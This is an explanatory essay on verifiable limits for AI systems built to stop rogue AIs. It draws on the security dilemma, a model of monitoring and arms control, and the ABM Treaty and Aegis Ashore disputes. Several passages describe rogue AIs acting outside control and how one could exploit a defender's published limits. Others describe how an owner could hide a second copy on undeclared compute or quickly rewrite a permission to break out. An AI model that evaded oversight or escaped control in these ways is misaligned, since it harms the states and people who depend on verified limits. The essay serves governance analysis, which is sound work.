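# Verifiable limits on a defender AI's actions, compute and reach

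## The defender, the rival and the rogue: what a verifiable limit must do

A defender AI is an AI system that a state or company builds to detect, block or disable hostile AI systems and other attackers. These attackers include rogue AIs, which act outside anyone's control and keep to no agreed limit. A state can want a defender without intending to attack its neighbours. But a system that can find a rogue AI inside a network, cut it off and destroy it has many of the skills needed to break into a network and wreck it. A rival, meaning a state or company that fears the owner could turn the defender against it, will notice this. Verifiable limits are one proposed answer. The owner restricts what the defender may do, how much computing it uses or where it can reach, and gives the rival a way to check.

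In a hypothetical case, State A runs a cyber-defence AI on 10,000 accelerators (chips specialised for training and running AI models) at one declared site. The AI is allowed only to find, isolate and delete hostile software on A's own networks. State B doubts this account. There may be 40,000 chips, a second copy may be running elsewhere, or the restriction to A's own networks may have been announced in a press release but not built into the software.

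Doubts like B's could lead to war. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a United States that gets powerful AI well before anyone else. They are unsure whether this would give it a decisive advantage over other states, but a rival that believed it would might attack early to prevent that. Promises don't help much. A state that would suffer for breaking a promise today may face few consequences once AI has made it far stronger, and even a sincere government can't bind its successors. More hopefully, Patell and Guest argue that a rival doesn't need to be certain, only confident enough to stay below the threshold for starting a war, and perhaps only until it catches up.

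### Why a defence can look like an attack

Political scientists call this predicament the security dilemma. Jervis (1978) gave the classic account in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. He argued that, with no government above them, states often make themselves safer by means that make others less safe. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size could also raid coasts and cut off trade, whatever the British government intended.

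Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. The first is whether offence or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory or to protect one's own. The second is whether observers can tell offence from defence, which depends on whether the weapons that protect a state also let it attack. A defensive advantage only eases the dilemma, but a visible difference between defence and offence "comes close to abolishing it", because peaceful states can then arm in ways that an aggressor would not, and a state planning an attack has to build something recognisably different first.

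Jervis combined the variables into four worlds. The worst is where offence has the advantage and looks just like defence. States that only want to keep what they have then buy the same arms as aggressors, and in a crisis they have reason to strike first. Where defence has the advantage but still looks like offence, the dilemma is milder, and Jervis thought most of history came closest to this. Where the two look different but offence has the advantage, peaceful states can recognise each other and get some warning of aggression, though attack remains tempting. The safest world is where defence has the advantage and looks different from offence.

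An unrestricted defender AI does badly on the second variable because B can't tell A's intentions from a file of model weights. Whether AI favours attackers or defenders in cyberspace is a separate question that no limit on A's system will settle.

Many people have doubted that offensive and defensive weapons can be told apart. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the world wars, thought a weapon's character depended on "which end of it you are looking at". Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which look purely defensive. Jervis accepts much of this but still thinks some cases are clear. The clearest sign that a weapon is defensive is that it can't move. A state with forts, fixed guns and a small army to man them is not much of a threat. Woodrow Wilson wanted to arm American merchant ships with guns only at the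 stern, so that they could not start a fight.

A visible limit on a defender AI is designed to have the same effect. But a fort stays put because it is made of stone, whereas A's AI stays on A's networks only because somebody configured it to. The limit therefore reassures B only as far as B can check it.

Two of Jervis's cautions still apply even if the check works. First, if offence is much stronger than defence, peaceful states will want offensive arms too, and A may well want an AI that can strike a rogue on foreign servers before the rogue reaches A. Second, a real defence can still help an aggressor. Hitler built a line of forts, and his foreign minister expected Central European countries to change their policies once they saw that France could not get past it.

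### A limit, its enforcement and its proof

Discussions of "verifiable limits" tend to conflate limits, enforcement and proof. A limit is a rule about what the defender may do or have. Enforcement makes the rule hard to break, and proof gives others evidence that it holds. Enforcement and proof can easily exist without each other. If A locked its rule into tamper-resistant hardware but showed B nothing, the rule would bind A's engineers but leave B as worried as before. If A instead let B fit a network tap, a simple device that copies the traffic on a data-centre cable for auditors to examine, the tap might reveal a breach but would not stop one. Some proposals aim to provide both, including the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, a tamper-protected processor that would check and could restrict what an AI chip does.

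The limits come in a few kinds, and A's defender is subject to all of them. Allowing it only to "find, isolate and delete" limits its permissions. The limit of 10,000 accelerators is a compute cap, an agreed maximum number of chips or amount of computation. Running the defender only at a single declared site is a geographic limit, and keeping it to "A's own networks" limits its network reach.

Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about what it is and what software it runs. It does not belong on that list, although people often put it there, because it proves what a chip is running without restricting it. A chip could sign an accurate statement that it was running attack software.

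In verification terms, A is the prover, which claims to keep a limit, and B is the verifier, which checks the claim. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes how they might do this without trusting each other. The prover's chips produce cryptographic commitments, short codes that make any later change to a record detectable without revealing the record. The prover then brings the records to a secure data centre that both sides oversee. There, software that both sides have inspected checks the records against the rules and releases only the result. Harack thinks existing commercial technology is good enough to start on less sensitive work, but would not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China to break it.

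Even a flawless proof of this sort covers only the chips that took part. B could confirm every fact about the 10,000 accelerators and still miss a second copy of the same AI running on undeclared compute, meaning AI chips that the prover has hidden from the verifier. Undeclared compute is a different problem and may be harder. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) distinguishes the hidden cluster, which someone has to detect, from work split across many firms or countries, which someone has to add up and attribute. Auditing the declared site more closely would not solve either problem.

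Jervis valued a visible difference between offence and defence partly because it gives warning. If an aggressor needs a while to build offensive weapons and can't disguise the work, others can prepare. For a defender AI, the equivalent of that build time is breakout time, which is how long the owner would need to remove a limit and use the system without it. Breakout time varies enormously between limits. A second large data centre takes many months to build, whereas an engineer with the right access might rewrite a permission in minutes. B must be able to detect the change and respond before the breakout is complete. Daley makes the same point about training, where a regime provides "information, not a warning" if it catches a forbidden run after the developer has trained and copied the model.

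### The price of being checked

It might seem that A should simply let B look at everything. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states so seldom do. In their model one state can arm in secret, another can monitor it, and a deal would save both of them money. In each round the first state can pay a cost k for a chance λ of getting new arms. If the attempt hasn't succeeded yet, monitoring catches it with probability τ. Let G be what the new arms would gain that state, compared with being caught and punished. Let S be the total that the two sides save by having a deal, and δ the weight they put on the next round. A deal that the first state won't secretly break is possible only if

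δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the most the other state can threaten to take away, multiplied by the chance that the cheating is discovered, either because it succeeds and becomes obvious or because monitoring detects it first.

So τ must be above some minimum, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. It must also stay below a maximum, the security requirement, because monitoring reveals more than compliance. Above that maximum, the monitoring state learns so much about the other's weak points that it gains more by exploiting them than by keeping the deal. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no level of openness meets both requirements. Without the security requirement, the model would always allow a deal, however strong the temptation.

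The inequality also shows why software is a hard case. Coe and Vaynman assume short rounds, so that λ is small and the monitoring state has time to react. As λ approaches 1, the term containing τ vanishes and better monitoring stops helping, which is the breakout problem. A permission that A can rewrite and exploit faster than B can respond is close to this case.

Their historical cases fit the model well. Between the wars the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build and which spies could count in the dock. They agreed no limits on aircraft, because civilian factories could switch to making bombers and only inspectors could have kept track. Britain refused inspectors, partly because they would have seen how low its stocks of war material were. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspections of presidential palaces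 and of the office that had concealed the programmes and also guarded Saddam Hussein. Officials in Washington took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. A more successful case is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for which the United States devised a sensor for a Soviet missile plant that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type while hiding the details of other missiles. Coe and Vaynman remark that warships should be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar effect.

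AI data centres fall in between. They are large and power-hungry, so they are hard to hide completely, but one cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research and military programmes at once. Daley points out that a monitor checking the use of such a cluster could learn how fast a state can mobilise its computing and where the bottlenecks are. The leak could be worse for a defender AI, because anyone who read a full log of what it found and deleted would learn where A's networks are weak.

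### How much proof is enough

Coe and Vaynman treat domestic quarrels over verification as mostly a result of this trade-off, but the nuclear test ban talks suggest that the quarrels are partly independent of it.

From 1958 to 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests. The main obstacle was underground explosions, which seismographs could not always tell from earthquakes. Scientists from both blocs met in Geneva in 1958 and concluded that 170 control posts could detect 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. The West wanted on-site inspections of suspicious tremors that remained unexplained, and the dispute narrowed to how many inspections to allow.

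The usual American figure in the early 1960s was 20 inspections a year. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, trace it to the idea of sampling a fifth of the unidentified events on Soviet territory. The Kennedy administration later treated eight to ten as enough to deter cheating, and Kennedy was privately willing to consider six or even five. In April 1963 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that the West had come down from about 20 to seven, while he had proposed three (State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963).

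No seismologist could have derived either number of inspections, seven or three. The State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963) records an estimate by William Foster, the head of the US disarmament agency, of 40 or 50 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union, perhaps half of which other American information could rule out. If so, 20 to 25 would remain. Seven inspections would cover roughly 30 percent of them, and three would cover 12 to 15 percent. Whether a one-in-seven chance of a visit is enough to deter a secret test depends on how much the cheat stands to gain and lose, and on how much risk the other side will accept. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, accepted some risk of cheating because he thought a world without a treaty was riskier. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to go on testing anyway.

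Khrushchev had his own reasons for limiting the number of inspections. If Moscow had let inspectors in, he wrote in his memoirs, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". In July 1963 he withdrew the offer of inspections. The treaty signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

The technical facts limited what each side could argue, but each still had a choice within those limits. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* draws a distinction that also suits AI, between monitoring, which is the gathering of data, and verification, which is a political judgement about whether a party complies. That judgement can be made in bad faith. *The politics of verification* (1993) describes how opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainties in American monitoring and then presented them as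 a fatal flaw. There will always be some gap in the evidence about A's 10,000 chips, and B's generals could treat it the same way.

### Two tests for any limit

One test for a limit on a defender AI is whether the rival can confirm it. The confirmation must meet a standard of proof that is politically acceptable on the rival's side, come early enough for the rival to respond to a breakout, and expose no more secrets than the owner will accept. The test also covers undeclared compute, since a limit on one copy of a system means little if the owner can run another unseen.

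The other test is whether a rogue AI can exploit the limit. Coe and Vaynman's model doesn't cover this because it has only two players. A rogue AI has signed no agreement, so nobody can punish it by withdrawing one, and it may be able to read whatever A publishes to reassure B. If B confirms that A's defender never acts outside A's networks, a rogue that knows this can attack from a rented server in a third country. A's system can throw it out each time it gets in but can't go after it. A rogue that also knows the size of the compute cap can try to keep all 10,000 accelerators busy at once. Whether these weaknesses would be a nuisance or would cripple the defender depends on the particular limit and on how much of it A has to disclose. A could keep the details secret from the rogue, but that would also hide them from B.

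## The ABM Treaty: limits on a defensive system, checked by satellite

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's long-range nuclear missiles. It lasted thirty years without on-site inspectors. Each side checked the other mainly by satellite, and the limits were suited to satellite observation. No other arms agreement is a closer precedent for verified limits on a defender AI, because the two governments restricted a defence over what it might allow its owner to do.

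### Why each side feared the other's shield

Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could stop a nuclear attack, but each had enough missiles to destroy the attacker afterwards, so neither had much reason to attack first. A missile shield upset this balance even though it could kill nobody by itself. Suppose one side has 1,000 missiles and the other has a shield that can stop 100 (the numbers are invented). The shield is nearly useless against a full attack. But if its owner strikes first and destroys 900 of the missiles on the ground, the shield can stop the remaining 100. A modest shield is therefore most useful to the side that attacks first. This was an unusual form of the security dilemma, because the weapon that frightened the rival really was defensive.

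The natural response to a missile defense is to build more missiles. Garwin writes in *Theater Missile Defense, National ABM Systems, and the Future of Deterrence* that the United States would have countered an effective Soviet defense with a larger missile force, decoys, and bombers and cruise missiles that went around it. Some of this happened even without an effective defense. The Soviet Union began building a system around Moscow in the 1960s, and partly for that reason the United States decided to deploy missiles that each carried several separately aimed warheads. The Soviet Union soon did the same, so both countries faced more warheads than before.

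In 1967 President Johnson and his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences were a mistake. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, the Soviet leadership came to agree only gradually. Yet that same year the United States started work on Sentinel, a light defence against a possible attack from China, so the problem of attackers other than the two superpowers is older than the treaty.

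### What the two sides limited

In the 1972 treaty, each government promised not to defend its whole territory and "not to provide a base for such a defense". The word "base" matters because a nationwide defense needs radars, which take years to build, and interceptors, which a factory can produce much faster. A country that already had the radars would have finished the slowest part. The treaty's detailed limits were meant to stop either side from getting that far undetected.

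The ABM Treaty allowed each side two defended areas, each with at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptor missiles at launch sites. The State Department (1972), explaining the treaty to President Nixon, counted 1,054 American launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles and about 1,618 Soviet ones, including those under construction. A hundred interceptors could do little against either force.

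Satellites could count fixed launchers well enough. By 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, their cameras could detect objects four inches across and identify objects four feet across. But satellites could not count interceptors in a warehouse. Counting those would have required visits to the factories and stores, so the treaty capped only the interceptors at launch sites. It also banned launchers that could fire several missiles at once or reload rapidly, and the two sides agreed not to put more than one independently guided warhead on an interceptor. A government with 500 interceptors in storage would still have needed hundreds of new launchers to use them together, and would have had to build those launchers in the open.

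The treaty also limited the area each side could defend. Each side was allowed two areas with a radius of 150 kilometres, one centred on its capital and the other containing missile silos. Their centres had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart. The Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* explains that this was to keep the two areas from growing into a regional defence. An ABM launcher outside these areas and the agreed test ranges was a violation, whatever its stated purpose. In 1974 the two governments cut the allowance to one area each. The Soviet Union kept Moscow, and the United States kept its site at Grand Forks, North Dakota, but later dismantled it because the protection was not worth the running costs. With only one site, either side would have had to build a nationwide defence almost from scratch.

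The treaty banned the development, testing and deployment of sea-based, air-based, space-based and mobile land-based systems. A country could stockpile mobile launchers and radars and then spread them out quickly, with little construction for a satellite to notice. Weapons in orbit would cover a whole country from the start. Jervis thought immobility was the clearest sign that a weapon was defensive. It also made the weapons possible to count and slow to build up.

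The negotiators had to decide when "development" began. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985) quotes the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, who told the Senate that the ban on development applied once a prototype or rough working model left the laboratory for field testing. One reason for drawing the line there was that satellites could not see laboratory work. Each side accepted that the other might be researching banned weapons, and counted on seeing field tests well before anyone could deploy the weapons.

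The radar limits did most to lengthen breakout time. Interceptors need radars to find incoming warheads and guide the missiles towards them. The best radars for this were large phased arrays, which steer their beams electronically and can follow many objects at once. They were too big to hide and, as the United States' *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) put it, they "take years to build". Outside a few permitted uses, the two sides agreed to keep each phased-array radar under a ceiling:

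mean emitted power (watts) × antenna area (square metres) ≤ 3,000,000

Under this limit, a radar with an antenna of 100 square metres could emit up to 30 kilowatts on average, and one with 300 square metres could emit up to 10. The product of average power and antenna area is a rough measure of how well a radar can search the sky, since a bigger antenna can make up for less power. The limit came from the smaller of the two large radars at Grand Forks. A photograph could show an antenna's area, but the other side had to estimate its power by other means, such as intercepting its signals.

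The treaty made an exception for early-warning radars because both countries wanted to know at once if an attack had begun. But these radars have much of what a missile defence needs, so the treaty let each side build new ones only along the edge of its territory, facing outward. The State Department explained that this would minimise their usefulness for defending the interior. A coastal radar that faces the sea can detect an incoming missile, but it is badly placed to track the warhead to a city behind it. It is also exposed to attack, which makes it a poor basis for a defence. The rule was easy to check without knowing how the operators used the data, because satellite photographs show where a radar stands and which way its antenna faces.

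Two further provisions made checking possible. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means", the treaty's term for satellites and other remote intelligence, or deliberately hide things from them. They also set up a Standing Consultative Commission where they could raise doubts in private. In the 1970s, for example, American intelligence saw a Soviet anti-aircraft radar operating during missile-defence tests. The Americans asked about it in the commission, the activity stopped, and in 1978 the two sides agreed on a definition of testing "in an ABM mode".

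Either party could withdraw from the treaty on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. A nationwide defence would have taken years to build, so most of the warning time came from the construction of concrete structures and radars, and little from the notice period.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In July 1983 an American satellite photographed a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in central Siberia that had been under construction for several years. The Los Angeles Times reported that cloud and the long Arctic night had delayed the discovery. The radar was some 740 kilometres from the nearest Soviet border and faced north-east, towards a border almost 3,000 miles (4,800 kilometres) away, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. This was plainly the wrong place for an early-warning radar.

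The Soviet government replied that the radar was not for early warning but for tracking objects in space, a use that the treaty exempted from both the power limit and the rule about borders. American officials pointed out that it looked like the other new Soviet early-warning radars and filled a large gap in their coverage. Satellites had shown where the radar stood and which way it faced, but the exemption depended on its purpose, which was much easier to dispute.

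In an internal Soviet note, Katayev (1986) conceded that the antenna's orientation broke Article VI. In public, the Soviet government stood by its earlier explanation and made countercharges. A Soviet paper, *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, complained about a new American phased-array radar at Thule in Greenland, outside the United States. The complaint had some force because the State Department had itself read Article VI in 1972 as ruling out future early-warning radars in third countries, though it had also said that existing ones were unaffected.

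Later evidence suggested that the Krasnoyarsk radar was poorly suited to directing interceptors. In 1985 the Los Angeles Times had described it as a future "battle manager" that could direct them over much of Soviet Asia from 1987. But when Moscow let a group from the US Congress visit in 1987, they found a shoddy, unfinished building with ordinary windows and no protection against nuclear blast. The radar's reported frequency suited long-range warning but not the precise tracking that interceptors need. Saving money was the most likely motive for choosing the site, because covering the same gap legally would have taken one or two radars in the remote north-east.

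The United States still insisted on demolition, saying in its 1988 statement that even a complete halt to construction would not be enough. That makes sense if the limit is meant to gain time, since a half-built radar gives its owner a head start of several years. In September 1989 the Soviet government agreed to dismantle the whole installation without conditions. A month later the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told parliament that a station "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids" had been an open violation, and that the leadership had needed four years to sort the matter out (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*).

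The episode is fairly encouraging as a test of satellite checking. The Americans found the radar late, but about four years before they expected it to operate, and a single radar fell far short of a national missile defense. By 1987 others could check too. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) noted that *Jane's Defence Weekly* had printed a picture of the site from a commercial Swedish firm. But correcting the violation took six years, and it happened because the Soviet government became willing to admit it, with little contribution from better photographs.

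### Sorting interceptors by speed

The treaty covered only defences against "strategic" missiles, roughly those that one superpower could fire at the other's homeland. Both sides could build defences against aircraft and shorter-range missiles, as long as they did not give these systems the ability to stop strategic missiles or test them in that role. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the United States had wanted the treaty to cover any system "capable of countering" strategic missiles, while the Soviet Union wanted it to cover only those "designed to counter" them. The American wording might have covered some 10,000 Soviet anti-aircraft missiles. In 1972 the negotiators settled on "a system to counter", which left open whether a system was covered because of its capability or its intended purpose.

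The gap became a practical problem in the 1990s. Iraq had fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991, and the United States wanted better "theatre" defences against short- and medium-range missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* explains why the old dividing line no longer worked. In 1972 both sides had treated a Soviet submarine-launched missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometres as strategic, but by the 1990s China had a theatre missile with a range of 3,500 kilometres. Under the old standard, a defence against the Chinese missile could count as a forbidden ABM system.

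Washington proposed that an interceptor should fall under the treaty only if it had demonstrated that it could destroy a target moving faster than 5 kilometres per second. The Chinese missile peaked at about that speed, and modern strategic missiles reached at least 7. Russia objected that a system might be able to stop Russian missiles without having done so in a test. It wanted to cap the speed of the interceptor itself at 3 kilometres per second, and to limit the number and location of theatre defences and the power of their radars. That cap would have allowed the US Army's planned interceptor, at about 2.8 kilometres per second, but not the Navy's designs, at 4 to 4.8.

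In September 1997 the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed a two-part compromise. The State Department's *First Agreed Statement of September 26, 1997, Relating to the ABM Treaty* (1997) exempted interceptors with speeds of up to 3 kilometres per second from the treaty's limits, provided they were not tested against targets faster than 5 kilometres per second or with a range above 3,500 kilometres. The Standing Consultative Commission's *Second Agreed Statement* (1997) applied the same test limits to faster interceptors and banned space-based interceptors. Each government would decide for itself whether a faster interceptor that stayed within the test limits was legal. The Arms Control Association's *SCC Parties Sign Agreements On Multilateralization, TMD Systems* notes that the United States had already cleared the Navy's system.

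The compromise did not resolve Russia's main worry. Other countries could check the test limits by tracking a test and working out the target's speed, but this showed only what the Americans had tried, and the interceptor might have been able to do more. The five states also promised not to deploy theatre defences "for use against each other" and to keep the scale of those defences in line with the theatre missiles they faced. Satellite photographs could give some idea of scale, but could not show which country an interceptor was meant to be used against.

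None of this took effect. Russia approved the texts in 2000 but, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, made START II, a treaty to cut strategic weapons, conditional on the US Senate ratifying them. The Arms Control Association attributes the failure to the Senate, but the Congressional Research Service (2006) reports that the Clinton administration never submitted the texts to it. Many in Congress opposed them anyway, either because they feared the texts would limit theatre defences or because they wanted the ABM Treaty to end.

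### Attackers outside the treaty

On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. According to the Arms Control Association's *Brief Chronology of START II*, he said the treaty made it harder for the government to protect Americans from "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks". The United States left on 13 June 2002, and Russia declared START II void the next day.

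Bush's argument illustrates the second test for a limit, which is whether an attacker who has signed nothing can take advantage of it. The treaty's limits were designed for an exchange between two superpowers, but they applied no matter who fired. A hundred interceptors would make little difference against a thousand missiles but might be plenty against five. The treaty kept the United States from defending itself against five mainly by allowing only a single fixed site and banning mobile and space-based systems. China and North Korea, which American critics of the treaty often named, had accepted no limit in return, and they could learn from its text that most American cities had no defence and that a legal one was years away.

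Any breakout time long enough to reassure a rival also slows the defender when a new attacker appears, unless the agreement treats the two cases differently. Moscow felt safe because the United States would need years to build a national shield. The United States would have needed the same years to respond if North Korea had acquired long-range missiles sooner than expected.

The main reply is that the parties could have amended the treaty. It had an amendment procedure, and they had already changed its terms in 1974. The commission's duties included considering changes in the strategic situation. The Clinton administration negotiated over amendments that would have allowed a limited national defence. The Bush administration instead proposed that both countries set the treaty aside, and Russia refused.

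Whether amending the treaty could have worked depends on what the United States needed. The Congressional Research Service mentions allowing more sites and interceptors and loosening the ban on sensors in space. Such a defence might have stopped a few North Korean missiles without weakening Russia's deterrent. But the extra radars and sensors would also have provided much of the base for a defence against a large attack, and interceptors could have been added later more quickly. So each amendment that helped against a third country would have shortened Russia's warning of a larger defence, and Russia had a veto. Some Americans expected amendments to become even harder to pass once Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joined as successors to the Soviet Union, since a proposal might then lose by four to one. Clinton's officials answered that those states had their own interests and had not made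 the talks on theatre defences any harder.

The treaty also may not have denied anyone much protection. Garwin argues that cheap decoys, such as balloons released in space alongside the warhead, defeat interceptors that work above the atmosphere. He thinks a country able to build the missiles could also make the balloons. In addition, no third party launched a long-range missile at the United States during the treaty's thirty years. The withdrawal is therefore good evidence that a government may abandon a two-party limit once it worries about a third party, but weaker evidence that a third party can profit from such a limit.

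The reply seems half right. The two sides could have amended the treaty, but the only amendment to its deployment limits that they brought into force tightened them. When one side most wanted to loosen the limits, it needed the consent of the country that feared its defence. Negotiators who expect third-party attackers would do better to agree at the outset which extra defences an attack or a new threat would permit, and for how long.

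### From radars to software

The treaty's basic method carries over to AI quite well. Its negotiators limited the parts of a missile defence that were large and slow to build, and worried less about the parts that a factory could produce quickly. For a defender AI, the nearest equivalent to a large radar is the data centre. To expand its declared site from 10,000 accelerators to 40,000, State A would probably need new buildings and power lines, which State B could watch for. A ban on deliberate concealment and a private commission for awkward questions would be as useful for data centres as they were for radars.

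The comparison starts to fail on visibility. An observer can infer a good deal about what a radar can do from its size, position and direction, whereas a data centre that runs a cyber-defence system looks the same from above as one that runs an attack system or a chatbot. Smith's line between the laboratory and the test range also helps little. Leaving laboratories alone was tolerable because a missile defence eventually had to come outside, where satellites could see it. But a developer can train, test and deploy an AI inside one building, or send a copy elsewhere as a file.

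A worse problem is how quickly a system can be changed. In 1985 the Office of Technology Assessment warned that a system might lack a banned ability only because of design features that its owner could easily alter. Its examples of such changes were putting the system on wheels, inserting a few electronic devices and "readjusting some control parameters". These were troublesome edge cases for a treaty about heavy construction, but they are close to the normal case for a defender AI, because its permissions are settings too. Russia and the United States later had a similar dispute over the launcher used at Aegis Ashore, the American missile-defence sites.

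## Aegis Ashore: a defensive launcher whose limits lay in its software

Aegis Ashore is a land version of the missile-defence system on US Navy warships. The United States chose Deveselu in Romania and Redzikowo in Poland as sites for shooting down short- and intermediate-range missiles. Under the plans described in the Atlantic Council's *Top Pentagon Official Disputes Russian Claims that Aegis Ashore Violates INF Treaty*, each site would have a launcher holding 24 interceptors and a building like a ship's deckhouse, with a radar and a command centre.

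Russia disliked having any American missile defences in Europe, but it also objected specifically to the launcher. The launcher closely resembles the Mark 41 (Mk 41), which is standard on many American and allied ships. Liang (2025) explains in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* that the Mk 41 can take many types of missile. One of them is the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that can hit land targets about 1,600 kilometres away. Russia feared that a site built to fire interceptors could also fire Tomahawks.

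### The charge and the reply

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It did not cover missiles fired from ships, so the United States could legally deploy Tomahawks on a cruiser but not at a ground site in Romania. According to the Azerbaijani news agency APA, the Russian foreign ministry argued that the Aegis Ashore launchers were similar to the Mk 41 and could launch Tomahawks, and it called the sites a "flagrant violation".

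In December 2017 the State Department responded to Russia's allegations in a fact sheet that appears in DefenseMirror's *US Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty*. It said that Aegis Ashore lacked the software, fire-control hardware, support equipment and other infrastructure needed to launch a Tomahawk. The launcher shared some structural parts with the Mk 41 but was "not the same launcher". The United States also cited its basing agreements with Romania and Poland, which recorded that the sites were defensive. Brian McKeon, a Pentagon official, had earlier conceded that the system "may look a lot like the system on a cruiser", but he also said it lacked the essential parts.

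The United States had the better legal case. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Sunday's US Missile Launch, Explained*, a launcher breached the treaty only if someone had used it to fire a banned missile from the ground, and nobody had done so with a Mk 41 while the treaty was in force. As in the 1990s talks on theatre missile defences, Russia worried about what the system could do, whether or not anyone had tried it.

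Moscow also had a tactical reason to press the point. Since 2013 the United States had been accusing Russia of building a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, and Russia had answered with charges of its own. The treaty's commission for such disputes met in November 2016 and again in December 2017. The first meeting made no progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). In January 2019 Russia put the 9M729 and its launcher on display, and it later complained that the Americans had ignored the demonstration. The Americans had some reason to ignore it, because a parked missile reveals little about its range. Each government was asking the other to accept a claim about a weapon's abilities based on its appearance and the owner's word.

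### Why looking could not settle it

Satellites had worked well for verifying the ABM Treaty, but they were little help here. A photograph of Redzikowo could show the deckhouse and the launcher, which Russia already knew about, but the American case rested on what the site lacked.

An inspector inside the site could have looked for some of these fairly easily, for example by opening the 24 cells to see what was in them. Rzeczpospolita's *Prawdziwe odstraszanie Rosji. kupując Tomahawki Polska chce zagrozić Moskwie* (2026) explains that a Tomahawk also needs a weapon-control system and a mission-planning centre to work out its route. An inspector who knew this equipment might have recognised it, although the planning centre could have been somewhere else.

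Software was much harder to check. Two identical computers can run different programs, and a visitor can't see the difference. Russian engineers would have needed to read the code and then confirm that the launcher actually ran it. Reading the code would probably also have taught them how the interceptors worked and how to evade them, so the check would have conflicted with Coe and Vaynman's security requirement. The Federation of American Scientists observed that without some access of this kind, Russia could rely only on an American promise.

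### The test of August 2019

The United States left the INF Treaty on 2 August 2019, citing Russia's 9M729 missile. On 18 August it fired a Tomahawk from a Mk 41 launcher on San Nicolas Island, off California, and the missile flew more than 500 kilometres. The Federation of American Scientists said the test looked improvised. The Pentagon seemed to have bolted a ship's launcher to a semi-trailer.

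A Pentagon spokesperson told the defence publication Janes that the system tested was not the Aegis Ashore system in Romania and Poland. The Federation of American Scientists expected the test to harden Russian suspicions anyway. Moscow did not adopt the American distinction. In October 2020, the *Statement by Vladimir Putin on additional steps to de-escalate the situation* still referred to "Aegis Ashore complexes with Mk-41 launchers".

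The test did not disprove the American account of the European sites, because the crew on San Nicolas Island could have brought every part that Romania lacked. The sixteen-day gap does not measure how long a conversion would take either, since American officials had announced in March that they would test a ground-launched Tomahawk in August. But the missile and the launcher already existed, and the Federation of American Scientists judged that combining them was not difficult, even at short notice. After the test, Russia could reasonably assume that the United States had everything it needed to fire Tomahawks from land and knew that the combination worked, which left delivery and installation as the remaining obstacle at Deveselu.

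The test would also have weakened the American legal position if the treaty had survived. Russia has since argued, about a different American launcher, that testing a banned missile from a launcher even once brought every launcher of that type under the treaty's ban. Under that rule, the legality of both European sites would have depended on whether their launcher was the same type as the Mk 41 or only looked like it.

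### The offer of January 2022

In his 2020 statement, Putin proposed that Russia inspect the Aegis Ashore sites and that NATO countries be allowed to inspect Russian bases in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, to confirm that no 9M729s were there. The offer accompanied a proposed moratorium on deploying such missiles, which NATO had already rejected on the grounds that Russia had deployed them.

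The United States made its own version of the offer on 26 January 2022, while Russian troops were gathering around Ukraine, in a confidential reply to Russia's demands for security guarantees. The Spanish newspaper El País published the reply a week later. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia, U.S., NATO Security Proposals* (2022), Washington was prepared to discuss measures to confirm that there were no Tomahawks at the two sites. In return, it wanted similar access to two bases of its choosing for ground-launched missiles in Russia. Romania and Poland would also have to consent. *The U.S. and NATO Deliver Written Responses to Russia's Security Demands* (2022), from the Polish research institute PISM, describes inspections as the most likely method and notes that Poland had suggested something similar more than a decade before.

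The choice of bases mattered because Russia might pick a place, such as Kaliningrad, where it had no 9M729s or could easily remove them. Even an honest inspection there would not show whether Russia had the missiles elsewhere. An owner of AI data centres could similarly offer inspectors the site least likely to reveal a violation.

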